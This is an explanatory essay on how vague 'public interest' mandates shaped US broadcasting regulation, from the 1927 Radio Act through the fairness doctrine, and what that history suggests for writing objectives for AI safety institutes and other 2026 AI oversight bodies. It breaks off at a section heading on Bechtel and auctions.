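# Vague public interest mandates for regulators and what they teach about writing objectives for AI oversight bodies

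## Mandates, delegation and the phrase "public interest"

A public interest mandate is a legal instruction that requires a public body to act for the public good and leaves it to decide what that involves. One of the best known is in the *United States Radio Act of 1927*. In that Act, passed in February, the U.S. Congress set up a five-member Federal Radio Commission and told it to grant broadcasting licences where doing so would serve "public convenience, interest, or necessity". Congress defined "radio communication" in the Act but did not define this licensing test.

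A regulator's mandate sets out what it must achieve, over whom, by what means and within what limits. The objective is the part that defines what the regulator is for. "Public interest" is an open standard, meaning that someone has to judge how it applies in each case, whereas a rule, such as a numerical limit, settles most cases in advance.

Governments now face the same drafting problem with artificial intelligence. Several have set up bodies to test or supervise the most advanced AI models, and most of those bodies have a very loose statutory objective or none. Broadcasting, utility and banking regulators have worked under loose instructions for most of a century, with mixed results.

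Congress had a particular reason to write a loose mandate in 1927. Legislators had written the previous radio law, from 1912, for telegraphy, and it left officials almost no judgement. In 1923 a federal appeals court ruled that the Secretary of Commerce had to license anyone who met the law's requirements, and in 1926 a court in Illinois ruled that he could not add his own conditions to a licence. Stations were then free to ignore their assigned frequencies, power and hours, which caused chaos on the air, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts*. The new Federal Radio Commission's *Annual Report* (1927) described "utter confusion within the broadcasting band".

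### The parts of a mandate

The 1927 Act is short, and it contains every part that a regulator's mandate normally has.

| Part | What it settles | In the Radio Act |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the body is for | Keep federal control of the airwaves; allow private use of them, but not ownership, for limited periods (s. 1) |
| Scope | Whom and what it covers | Transmissions that cross, or interfere across, a state or national border (s. 1), but not government stations (s. 6) |
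| Decision standard | The test for each decision | "public interest, convenience, or necessity" (s. 11) |
| Factors | What the body must weigh | Fair, efficient and equitable service among states and communities (s. 9); the applicant's citizenship, character, finances and technical ability (s. 10) |
| Burden of proof | Who loses when the evidence is thin | The applicant, for a new licence or a renewal (s. 11); to revoke a licence, the commission must state a cause (s. 14) |
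| Powers | What the body can do | Assign frequencies, power and hours, make regulations, summon witnesses (s. 4); revoke licences (s. 14); no censorship (s. 29) |
| Procedure | How it must go about it | Sworn written application (s. 10); a hearing before a refusal (s. 11); thirty days' notice before a revocation (s. 14) |
| Appointment | Who picks the decision-makers | The President, with Senate consent; one member from each of five zones, at most three from one party, none with a financial stake in radio (s. 3) |
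| Funding | Who pays | Congress, by appropriation (s. 37) |
| Right to sue | Who can take the body to court | Applicants whom it refuses and licensees whose licences it revokes (s. 16) |

The Act looks much less vague than its reputation suggests. Congress capped broadcasting licences at three years and denied them to any company in which foreigners could vote more than a fifth of the stock. Many exact provisions like these surround the phrase "public interest", and they settled some questions it left open.

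The objective, however, is incomplete. Section 1 covers federal control and the terms on which private parties may use the airwaves, but not what listeners should get from the arrangement. The commissioners had to supply that themselves, and in their first report they attributed it to public opinion, which "assumed" that Congress had created them to bring order "in the interest of the radio broadcast listener".

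Two less famous provisions probably mattered as much as the phrase "public interest". The first implicitly put the burden of proof on applicants, because the commission had to find that a licence would serve the public before granting it, and again at every renewal. The second, section 16, let only people who held or wanted a licence go to court. A company could appeal a refusal, but a listener who thought the commission had licensed the wrong company could not, so any legal pressure on the meaning of "public interest" came from licence holders and applicants.

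### From Lord Hale to the radio commission

The phrase "public interest" is much older than the commissions that apply it. Scheiber's *Affected With a Public Interest* traces it to Sir Matthew Hale, an English chief justice. In a treatise written about 1670 and first printed in 1787, Hale described a third kind of property between the purely private and the public. Some navigable waters, for example, had a private owner, but the public could largely control them because it used them.

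The U.S. Supreme Court took up Hale's words in *Munn v. Illinois*. Illinois had capped the price of storing grain, and Munn, who owned a grain elevator in Chicago, argued that the cap deprived him of property without due process of law. The Court upheld the cap on 1 March 1877 by seven votes to two. According to Oxford University Press's notes on the case, property "clothed with a public interest" meant property whose use affected the community at large. Chief Justice Waite, quoting Hale, reasoned that such property "ceases to be *juris privati* only", or a matter of private right alone. He wrote that its owner "must submit to be controlled by the public for the common good", a sentence that later courts quoted repeatedly.

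In *Munn*, the Court used the phrase only to decide whether government could regulate a business at all. The Illinois legislature had set the maximum price itself, so no official had to work out what the public interest required of a particular grain elevator.

Under the *Transportation Act of 1920*, a railroad needed a certificate of "public convenience and necessity" from the Interstate Commerce Commission before it built a new line, and a finding of "public interest" before it took over another railroad by lease or share purchase. Congress did not define either term. In *ICC v. Parker*, a 1945 case about road haulage, the U.S. Supreme Court held that "public convenience and necessity" carried "connotations which have evolved from the half-century experience of government" in regulating transport.

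That is a reasonable answer for railways. The Interstate Commerce Commission had existed since 1887, and by 1920 shippers, carriers and courts had a fair idea of what it cared about. In 1927 Congress applied the same words to radio, an industry about seven years old that had no such history to give them meaning.

Public interest mandates spread anyway. In *In Search of the Public Interest* (2023), law professor Jodi Short counted 1,280 appearances of "public interest" in the US Code, most of them attached to powers that Congress had given to agencies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which replaced the Federal Radio Commission in 1934, must apply the phrase in more than 100 kinds of decision. Kahn (1984), in *Documents of American Broadcasting*, still called it "that elusive phrase" after half a century of use.

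### Why legislatures write loosely

Handing decisions to an agency is called delegation, and political scientists have offered four main explanations for it.

The simplest reason to delegate is expertise. Members of Congress recognize that they do not know what concentration of benzene in the air is safe. Even the Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates against broad delegation, concedes that Congress lacks this kind of knowledge. Its *Statutory Delegations and Detailed Instructions* (2025) argues that Congress can and often does write clear directions, but accepts that Congress almost never sets a figure that depends on technical fact-finding, such as a limit on lead in drinking water.

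Another explanation is that legislators who disagree about policy can still agree on vague wording. Short quotes the federal judge J. Skelly Wright, who observed in 1972 that a divided or uncertain Congress finds it easier to pass "some vague language about the 'public interest'" and leave the rest to the agency.

Writing detailed mandates also takes time that legislators could spend on something voters notice, and the details go out of date. The political scientist Terry Moe added that today's majority, fearing the next one, may write instructions so exact that no successor can bend them, burdening the agency with procedures that stop it from doing its job.

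The last explanation is that delegation helps members of Congress avoid blame. David Schoenbrod, a prominent critic of delegation, argues that it lets them vote for clean air or safe workplaces while an agency takes the anger over the costs.

Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *Delegating Powers*, combine these explanations. They compare Congress to a firm deciding whether to make a part or buy it. Writing the detail in committee takes time, involves vote-trading and relies on members who lack expertise. Letting an agency write it means giving up some control. On each issue, legislators who want re-election choose the option that does them less political harm.

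Their opening example is the closing of military bases. After a round of closures in the 1970s angered members, Congress required a full environmental study before any more, and closures stopped for a dozen years. Members could not draw up a list themselves, because anyone whose district was on it would rally everyone who feared being next. They did not trust the Defense Department to do it either, so in 1988 they gave the choice to a twelve-member commission under set limits. No more than half of its staff could come from the department. The Secretary of Defense had fifteen days to accept or reject the whole list, and Congress then had forty-five working days to block it, also without amendments. The commission named 86 bases for closure, and the list went through.

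Congress left the substance open and made the procedure exact, and that worked, though one of the exact provisions worked less well. The law allowed a base to be closed only if the savings would outweigh the costs within six years. A Virginia congressman had asked for this prudent-sounding clause because the base in his district, Fort Monroe, still held unexploded Confederate shells, and the clean-up would have cancelled out the savings for at least twenty-five years. Fort Monroe stayed open. Precise wording can serve a private interest just as vague wording can, and the interest is harder to spot.

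### What American statutes look like

Epstein and O'Halloran tested their account on 257 important US laws from 1947 to 1992. They set out the method and results in a companion article, *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (1999). For each law they took the share of major provisions that gave the executive some discretion, and called it *r*. They then counted how many of fourteen kinds of constraint the law contained, such as time limits, reporting duties, public hearings or a right of appeal. With *k* kinds present, the discretion score was

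*d* = *r* − *r* × (*k*/14).

A law with 40 provisions, 12 of which delegate authority, has an *r* of 0.30. If it includes four kinds of constraint, its score falls to about 0.21.

The average law scored 0.18. Twenty-five of the 257 delegated nothing, and most of those dealt with tax, Social Security or the minimum wage, where members like to distribute benefits themselves. Only nine scored above 0.5. The high scorers covered fields such as defence, health research and pollution, where, on the study's interpretation, a good law wins few votes and a bad one loses many. Laws on complex subjects delegated more. Divided government, in which different parties control the presidency and at least one chamber, lowered the score by about 0.04, roughly a fifth of the average. Over the postwar decades the share of delegating provisions stayed fairly constant while the constraints increased.

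If the account is right, a legislature dealing with advanced AI would be tempted to delegate broadly, because the subject is technical, politicians get little credit for preventing accidents, and the failures could be spectacular. Hostility between the parties would make it less willing to delegate.

The measure counts every provision equally, though, and this weakness matters for phrases like "public interest". A clause that lets an official pick the format of a report weighs as much as a clause that lets him license an industry, so Congress could score low on this index and still delegate the most important decision. The count of laws with no delegation also looks too high. *How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies* (Clouser McCann and Shipan, 2021) searched statutory text and records of agency rulemaking instead of summaries, and found some delegation in more than 99 percent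 of significant laws from 1947 to 2016.

Later work supports the broader picture that Congress delegates constantly but in detail. Farhang (2021), in *Legislative Capacity & Administrative Power Under Divided Polarization*, found that the number of separate regulatory commands enacted in each two-year Congress rose from about 159 in 1969 to 258 in 2008, and that Congress wrote them in growing detail. Agencies helped enforce or elaborate 88 percent of the commands in the laws Farhang studied. The Pacific Legal Foundation opposes general grants of power, yet its *A database to track the administrative state like never before* classes only 37 percent of the more than 56,000 delegations behind federal regulations as general, which leaves a majority that are specific. In Legal Planet's *Does the US have a delegation problem* (2019), a law professor compared the US with Canada and found that Canadian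 law delegates considerably more.

So even in the United States, which made the phrase "public interest" famous, wholly open mandates are less common than statutes that combine an open standard with exact provisions, as the Radio Act of 1927 did.

### How a mandate can fail

A vague mandate leaves a regulator room to go wrong in several ways. One is capture, in which an industry steadily shifts the regulation it faces away from the public interest and towards its own interests. For example, a commission would be captured if it renewed every network's licence because the networks supplied its data, its witnesses and its members' next jobs.

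Bureaucratic drift is an agency's movement away from what the legislature that wrote its mandate wanted, and it can happen without any industry influence. Epstein and O'Halloran explain why it can persist. Reversing an agency by statute ordinarily requires the agreement of the House, the Senate and the President, so the agency can move policy towards its own preferences as long as one of the three prefers the new position to the old. Suppose Congress had wanted many small local stations and the radio commissioners preferred a few powerful ones. If the Senate alone came to prefer the powerful ones, the commissioners' policy would stand.

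Coalitional drift occurs when an agency changes direction because new politicians control it, even though the text of its mandate stays the same. For example, a new president might fill three of an agency's five seats with people who think the public interest calls for fewer limits on ownership, and they then remove the limits.

Judicial review, in which a court examines whether an agency acted within its powers and gave adequate reasons, is the usual but partial remedy. In *Heitmeyer v. FCC* (1937), the commission had refused a station licence on financial grounds. The appeals court in Washington overturned the refusal, in part because the commission had never stated the financial standard the applicant was supposed to have missed.

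Different parts of a mandate guard against different failures. The ban on commissioners with money in radio was aimed at capture. Six-year terms and the limit of three members from one party slow coalitional drift. More precise factors leave less room for bureaucratic drift, and the right to sue determines which mistakes can reach a court. Drafters therefore need to decide which parts of a mandate must be precise and which can safely stay open, for an AI oversight body as for a radio commission. If strict appointment rules, a clear burden of proof and a broad right to sue are enough to keep an agency honest, drafters can leave "public interest" about as vague as Congress left it in 1927. Otherwise, the mandate needs to define the body's purpose.

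## What AI oversight bodies are now told to do

Most public bodies that oversee advanced AI have no mandate like the public interest one Congress gave the radio commission in 1927. The British and American governments each announced an institute in November 2023 to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. No legislature wrote the instructions for these AI safety institutes, which depend on developers to hand over models voluntarily. The European Union, California, New York and South Korea have since passed laws that give the bodies in charge quite different duties.

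The table is current as of December 2026. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

| Body | Legal basis | What it is told to achieve | Power over developers | Answers to | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government policy paper, 2023 | "Minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden AI advances | None | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None in law |
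| US CAISSI | Commerce Department statement, 2025 | Serve as "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing | None | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department | None in law |
| EU AI Office | European Commission decision, 2024, and the EU AI Act | Implement the Act | Demand documents and test models; the Commission can fine developers or order a recall | European Commission | Commission must list the models that pose systemic risk |
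| California Office of Emergency Services | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No objective; collect incident reports and risk summaries | None; the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation | Governor | Yearly anonymised summary of incidents, from 2027 |
| New York office in the Department of Financial Services | RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Assess large developers | The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Superintendent of Financial Services | Yearly report |
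| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Protect people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks, and maintain trust | None; the ministry can issue orders | Ministry of Science and ICT | None in the article that creates it |

### How the texts compare with "public interest"

The British objective is narrower than "public interest" and easier to check. Someone could establish afterwards whether an advance in AI had caught the government off guard, whereas nobody can check "public interest" in this way. But the institute would meet its objective in full by accurately predicting a disaster, even if nobody prevented it. The founding paper leaves the response to ministers and states that the institute is not a regulator.

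The American text, the Commerce Department's statement of June 2025, names industry as the beneficiary. It also tells the centre to test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. These tasks are fairly specific, but the statement doesn't rank them, so a director who finds that a developer's model is dangerous has to work out what the centre should do as industry's point of contact. In spring 2026 the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and its director at the time, Chris Fall, described the work as "in the public interest", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The Commerce statement does not require the work to be in the public interest.

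The EU AI Office has the most extensive legal basis. It implements the AI Act, and Article 1 lists the Act's purposes: a working internal market, the uptake of trustworthy AI, innovation, and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the environment. This list is more specific than "public interest" because it names the interests that count, but officials must still make the hard decision of how much innovation to give up for how much safety. The Act is more exact about enforcement. The Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

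California's legislators instead wrote exact definitions without an objective. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, but no state official has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

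*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that American state bills define catastrophe by high thresholds for deaths or financial losses, while the EU also counts infrastructure disruption, rights violations and environmental harm. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. California and New York dropped mandatory outside evaluation from their final texts, but Illinois kept it.

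California's legislators chose this design because they didn't know enough to write a standard. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may entrench bad policy, and one that waits may leave people exposed. SB 53 therefore has companies manage their own risks and disclose how, so that later laws can rest on better evidence. That is reasonable for now. An office that only files reports can manage without an objective, but once it has more reports than it can follow up, it needs some view of which ones matter most. *Trust but Verify* counts the triage of incident reports among the choices that will shape how California manages risk for years.

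South Korea's AI Basic Act comes closest to setting out for the institute itself what the public should get from it. But the Act only permits the minister to operate an institute for this purpose, so a minister who disliked its work could presumably close it without breaking the law.

### Money and reporting lines

The American centre's annual allocation is $10 million, the figure given in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the summer, gives about $15 million for 2026 because it adds half of a $10 million loan that the centre is spreading over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal government systems. The annual allocation is the better guide to what the centre can plan on.

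The same difference explains why the two reports give different ratios of British to American funding. The Associated Press puts British funding at about eight times the American level, and Transformer puts it at almost six times. Both ratios imply a budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year for the UK institute, which also has more than three times the staff of the American one. The EU office enforces rules as well as testing models, and in 2024 the Commission said it would employ more than 140 people.

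CAISSI is formally part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose head is also the centre's acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been required to report informally to a White House office as well. Critics fear that politicians could alter or bury the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the President might bring it more attention and money, and both groups could be right. No statute sets out the centre's role, so the administration could make the change without asking Congress, although a pending House bill would write the role into law.

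### What differs when a body can only advise

The radio commission had to rule on every application, and a disappointed applicant could challenge the ruling in court. Repeated rulings and challenges can slowly give a phrase like "public interest" a meaning. An AI safety institute does not grant or refuse anything, so companies have no decisions to challenge in court, and the institute's objective could stay vague indefinitely.

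For the same reason, vague wording does less direct harm. An institute can't shut a company out of the market by misreading its objective. The greater danger is that people ignore the institute. Transformer found that CAISI was only peripherally involved in 2026 when the administration restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models and delayed one of OpenAI's, even though CAISI seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days earlier. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

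Lack of power can't be the whole explanation, because the UK institute has none either and seems to do better. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for the same models listed several vulnerabilities that the UK institute had found, and none from CAISI. Money and staff probably account for some of the difference, and connections may too, though none of these are in the UK institute's founding objective. Its chief technology officer is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

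Publication matters more for an adviser than for a licensing body. A radio commissioner who gave no speeches still had to issue or refuse licences, but an institute that can't publish may have no effect visible outside government. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from releasing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why. They could not point to a breach of duty, because no law required the centre to publish. California's and New York's yearly reports are modest, but officials there will have to produce them whoever is governor.

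### The American arrangements of autumn 2026

The federal government has added several layers of oversight on top of CAISSI, none of them created by statute. The earliest is an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A model that was dangerous in biology but unremarkable at hacking would apparently not be covered. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. NIST, which CAISSI is part of, has only a consulting role.

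Section 3(c) bars using the order to create a mandatory licence, and under section 5(c) the order gives no one a right to sue. The Radio Act put the burden of proof on applicants and let them appeal. Under the order, developers have nothing to prove, and a company or citizen who thinks the NSA has set the threshold badly can't use the order to challenge it. In *Heitmeyer* a court could fault the FCC for applying an unstated standard, but courts largely can't review a secret threshold in a voluntary scheme that way.

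Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) cites a person familiar with the official briefing, who said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition. Various officials, rather than a single agency, would run the review. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appeared to be outside the scheme.

On 29 September, six AI developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In the fullest description of the accord, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said companies will run internal controls and risk reviews, bring in outside auditors, and have their boards independently review the auditors' findings (The Hitavada, 2026, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*). The accord leaves room for later legislation (Free Press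 Journal, 2026, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord sets out its procedures in fairly definite terms but leaves their purpose vague. That can work, as it did for closing military bases in 1988, but the base commission's list of closures took effect unless the Secretary of Defense or Congress stopped it. An audit under the accord, by contrast, ends with a report to the company's own board. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

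The quality of the auditors therefore matters a great deal. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits them. Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of audit and would gain from a rule requiring accredited auditors, but the question is fair, because an auditor who depends on a developer for repeat business has an obvious reason to be lenient.

On 4 October, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent as members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its stated aim is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). This is clearer than "public interest", but it is about national rivalry, and a country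 could achieve it and still have serious accidents. The Force does plan to consult public interest groups, consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

The new names don't narrow anyone's scope. An order of 29 September replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). For now, the new term keeps the legal definition of artificial intelligence, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), so it covers ordinary software as well as anything superhuman. The order gave the President's science adviser until 28 November to propose a definition for Congress to enact.

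The Force's main job is to put the accord into operation, and Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). The idea dates back to at least July, when *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) described plans for a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers.

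FINRA has a much stronger mandate than an AI version set up with Clayton's permission alone would have. The Securities Exchange Act requires FINRA's rules to protect "investors and the public interest". Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government regulator, reviews FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. The AI version would have no statutory purpose and no power to make developers join. Its supervisor would be an intelligence chief with no authority from Congress over developers' safety standards.

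## How a regulator gives meaning to an open phrase: American broadcasting

The Federal Radio Commission and its successor, the FCC, had to turn "public interest, convenience, or necessity" into reasons for licensing one station and refusing another. Their criteria changed repeatedly between 1928 and the 1990s. Congress kept the phrase, copying it from the Radio Act into the Communications Act of 1934.

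### The first criteria

When the commission started work, there were too many stations. In July 1928 it held two weeks of hearings at which 164 stations had to show that they deserved to stay on the air. Kahn reports that there were 62 fewer broadcasters afterwards, and that fewer than half of the 164 came through unscathed.

Critics at the hearings pressed the commission to define the phrase precisely. On 23 August 1928 it replied that no definition could foresee every case and that the Supreme Court would probably define the phrase gradually. It then published some principles. A station had to hold its assigned frequency and keep to a schedule that listeners could find out in advance. It should not use its airtime to abuse a rival broadcaster. In a large city it should not rely mainly on phonograph records, because people there could buy the records themselves. Advertising had to be incidental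 to some real service. The commission reluctantly made an exception for places like Iowa, where listeners apparently liked to hear merchandise prices read out, though it suspected that it had heard only the broadcasters' side.

The last principle made the test comparative. More people wanted to broadcast than the frequencies could hold, so stations that gave the least service "must be sacrificed for those who give the most". This was the most useful principle, because commissioners who can't define good service may still be able to say which of two stations provides more of it.

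In 1929, in a dispute among stations that included the Great Lakes Broadcasting Company, the Federal Radio Commission borrowed a meaning for "public interest" from public utilities. It had to choose which kind of utility a station resembled. A station like a telegraph company would have to carry anyone's message at a regulated price, while one like a water or electricity company would have a duty to the people who receive its service. The commission chose the second comparison, and in 1934 Congress specified in the Communications Act that broadcasters were not common carriers, the legal term for businesses that must serve all comers.

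It followed from this choice that a station should not discriminate among its listeners, just as an electricity company may not discriminate among its customers. A station whose programmes interested only a small part of its audience was discriminating against the rest. Each station therefore had to meet the "tastes, needs, and desires" of all substantial groups with a well-rounded schedule of music, religion, education, news, public debate, weather and market reports. Stations run by churches or political movements, which the commission called "propaganda stations", would get the less desirable frequencies. Advertisers also used the airwaves for private ends, but the commission tolerated them because they paid for the service.

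Each step is open to dispute, and the demand for well-rounded schedules is probably the weakest. Four specialised stations in one city may serve its listeners better than four that all try to please everyone. The FCC came to accept this view for radio and left music formats to the market, a policy the Supreme Court upheld in 1981.

### Brinkley's licence

The first important test in court involved KFKB in Milford, Kansas, one of the most popular radio stations in the country. John R. Brinkley, who controlled it, had bought his medical degrees from diploma mills and made a fortune by implanting goat glands in men who hoped to recover their virility. In three half-hour programs a day, he read out letters from people he had never met, diagnosed their illnesses and told them which of his numbered remedies to buy. On 1 April 1930 he prescribed for 44 people and recommended his own preparations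 to all but ten. Between February and April that year, about nine-tenths of the station's income of $37,901 came from his hospital and from druggists who sold his remedies.

The commission voted three to two against renewing the licence. It found that prescribing for unseen patients endangered public health and that Brinkley ran the station in his own interest. He appealed, arguing that this was censorship, which the Radio Act forbade. In February 1931 the appeals court in Washington ruled for the commission. The judges reasoned that nobody had inspected his broadcasts in advance, and that a regulator deciding on a renewal could consider what the station had done under its last licence. Brinkley also bore the burden of proof.

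The decision settled that the public interest was different from what interested the public, and that the commission could judge past programmes. The power to judge programmes was easy to misuse. In 1932 the same court upheld the commission's refusal to renew the licence of KGEF, a Los Angeles station controlled by the Reverend Robert Shuler. An examiner had heard ninety witnesses and recommended renewal. The commission overruled him, partly because Shuler had attacked the Catholic Church and because his talks were sensational rather than instructive. Brinkley had put patients at risk of poisoning. The harm in Shuler's case was harder to separate from the commissioners' dislike of his opinions, although courts had twice convicted him of using his talks to try to obstruct justice.

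### The Blue Book and the 1960 statement

The FCC paid little attention to programmes in its first decade and approved renewals in batches. It began to examine them in detail in 1945, and in March 1946 it published a report that became known as the Blue Book, after its cover. It promised to consider four things when it issued or renewed a licence:

- unsponsored programmes, broadcast at hours when people were awake to hear them;
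- local live programmes;
- discussion of public issues;
- restraint in advertising.

The Blue Book defended the FCC's right to consider programmes at all by pointing to what Congress had known in 1934. The Radio Commission had been asking applicants since 1927 how much time they gave to entertainment, religion, education, farming and so on. The broadcasters' own trade association had told Congress that judging a station's service was the commission's "manifest duty". The Senate had also considered an amendment that would have reserved a quarter of broadcasting facilities for religious, educational, labour and other non-profit groups. Senator Dill, who sponsored both the 1927 and 1934 Acts, opposed it, arguing that the commission already had the power to achieve the same result. The amendment failed, so Congress had knowingly chosen an open standard over a numerical rule.

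The FCC did not use the power as Dill had expected. The Blue Book asked for a "reasonable proportion" of unsponsored programmes without giving a figure, and it left most of the work of improving programmes to the industry, critics and listeners' groups. Kahn describes the FCC's policy statements on programming as "marginally enforced". The FCC rarely refused to renew a licence because of a station's programmes, and when it did, the courts tended to uphold the decision because the licensee had also misled the commission.

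In July 1960, after scandals over rigged quiz shows and secret payments to disc jockeys, the FCC tried again to define the public interest. It listed fourteen elements that a station's service would usually include, from children's programmes and local talent to sport, farming and service to minority groups. It also dropped the Blue Book's preference for unsponsored programmes. A station's main duty was now to find out what its community needed and respond to it. A regulator can check whom a station consulted more easily than it can judge whether a schedule is good, but a procedural test like this can become a form-filling exercise.

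### The fairness doctrine

The best-known requirement that the FCC drew from the phrase was the fairness doctrine. In a 1941 case about the Boston station WAAB, the commission had ruled that a broadcaster could not be an advocate. On 1 June 1949 it reversed itself and allowed stations to broadcast their own opinions. But under what became the fairness doctrine, they had to give reasonable time to controversial issues of public importance and give opposing views a reasonable chance to be heard.

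The doctrine let a licensee choose the speakers and the format, and it did not require equal time or balance within a single programme. The FCC asked whether the licensee's overall coverage had been reasonable. Deciding what counted as a controversial issue also took judgement. In June 1967 the commission told WCBS-TV in New York that a station carrying cigarette advertisements had to give significant time to the case against smoking, a requirement the commissioners of 1949 had probably not foreseen.

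The constitutional test began in November 1964, when a small radio station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast a talk in which the evangelist Billy James Hargis attacked Fred Cook, the author of a critical book about Senator Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, the station refused, and the FCC ordered it to provide the time. The broadcasters argued that the order violated their freedom of speech.

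In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the commission. The Court reasoned that far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so the government had to exclude most of them, and nobody had a constitutional right to monopolise a frequency. It put the rights of viewers and listeners before those of broadcasters. It added that there would be time to reconsider if experience showed that the fairness doctrine reduced discussion of public issues.

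The FCC used that qualification in 1985, when it concluded after an inquiry that stations were avoiding controversy for fear of complaints, and that cable and thousands of new stations had ended the old scarcity. The number of outlets had indeed grown, but the evidence of self-censorship was weaker because much of it came from broadcasters, who wanted the fairness doctrine gone. The commission kept enforcing the doctrine for the time being because Congress had referred to it in a 1959 amendment and might have made it law. In 1986 the appeals court in Washington ruled that the amendment had not done so.

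Congress passed a bill to write the fairness doctrine into the Communications Act, but President Reagan vetoed it in June 1987. On 4 August the FCC voted four to none to stop enforcing the doctrine, in a case about a television station in Syracuse, New York, that had run advertisements in favour of a nuclear power plant without giving opponents enough time. In 1989 the appeals court upheld the repeal because the FCC could reasonably find that the doctrine no longer served the public interest. The court did not decide whether the doctrine was unconstitutional.

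The commission thus found that the public interest called for adopting the doctrine in 1949 and for abolishing it in 1987. Changes in technology explain part of the reversal. The rest came from new commissioners who trusted markets more than their predecessors did, and from a President who agreed with them and vetoed a bill to keep the doctrine that had passed both houses of Congress.

### Choosing between rival applicants

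The 1928 principle that the better station should win gave commissioners no method for comparing applicants who had never run a station. For decades the FCC held long comparative hearings and reached results that critics called arbitrary. In July 1965 it published a policy statement with two main aims, the best practicable service and the widest possible spread of control over the media.

The statement listed the factors and roughly how much each one counted. Owning few or no other media outlets was "of primary significance". Having owners who worked full-time at the station was "of substantial importance", and counted for more if they lived locally. Programme plans mattered only if they differed substantially, and past records only if they were unusually good or bad. Efficient use of the frequency could also count.

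Suppose two companies, Riverside and Summit, apply for a town's only vacant television channel. Riverside's majority owner has always lived in the town, would manage the station full time, and also owns the town's weekly newspaper. Summit belongs to investors in the state capital, 150 miles away, who own a large radio station there and would hire a manager. Two commissioners could read the same statement as follows.

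| Factor | First commissioner | Second commissioner |
|---|---|---|
| Other media | Roughly even. A weekly is a small medium, and the statement allows large interests elsewhere in the state to count for more | Clearly favours Summit. Interests in the town itself normally count most, and it has few other sources of local news |
| Owners' work at the station | Strongly favours Riverside, whose owner is local and full time | Favours Riverside, but the factor is only "of substantial importance" |
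| Programme plans | No substantial difference | No substantial difference |
| Past record | Both average, so ignored | Both average, so ignored |
| Licence goes to | Riverside | Summit |

Both commissioners' readings are consistent with the 1965 statement, which warned that the factors had no absolute values, that commissioners' views would change as the membership changed, and that the commission need not decide every case as it had decided similar ones before. Two members of the commission still dissented from the statement because they thought it left too little flexibility.

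The criteria also caused controversy when they threatened an existing station. The statement was not meant to cover renewals, but in 1969 the FCC used its criteria to choose a challenger over the holder of a Boston television licence. Alarmed broadcasters asked Congress for protection. When a bill stalled, the FCC issued a new policy in 1970 that practically guaranteed renewal to any station without serious programming deficiencies. The appeals court struck that policy down in 1971, and the commission went back to deciding case by case, consistently favouring incumbents. In 1982 the court accepted a standard that gave a licensee more credit the better its past service had been.

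### *Bechtel* and the move to auctions

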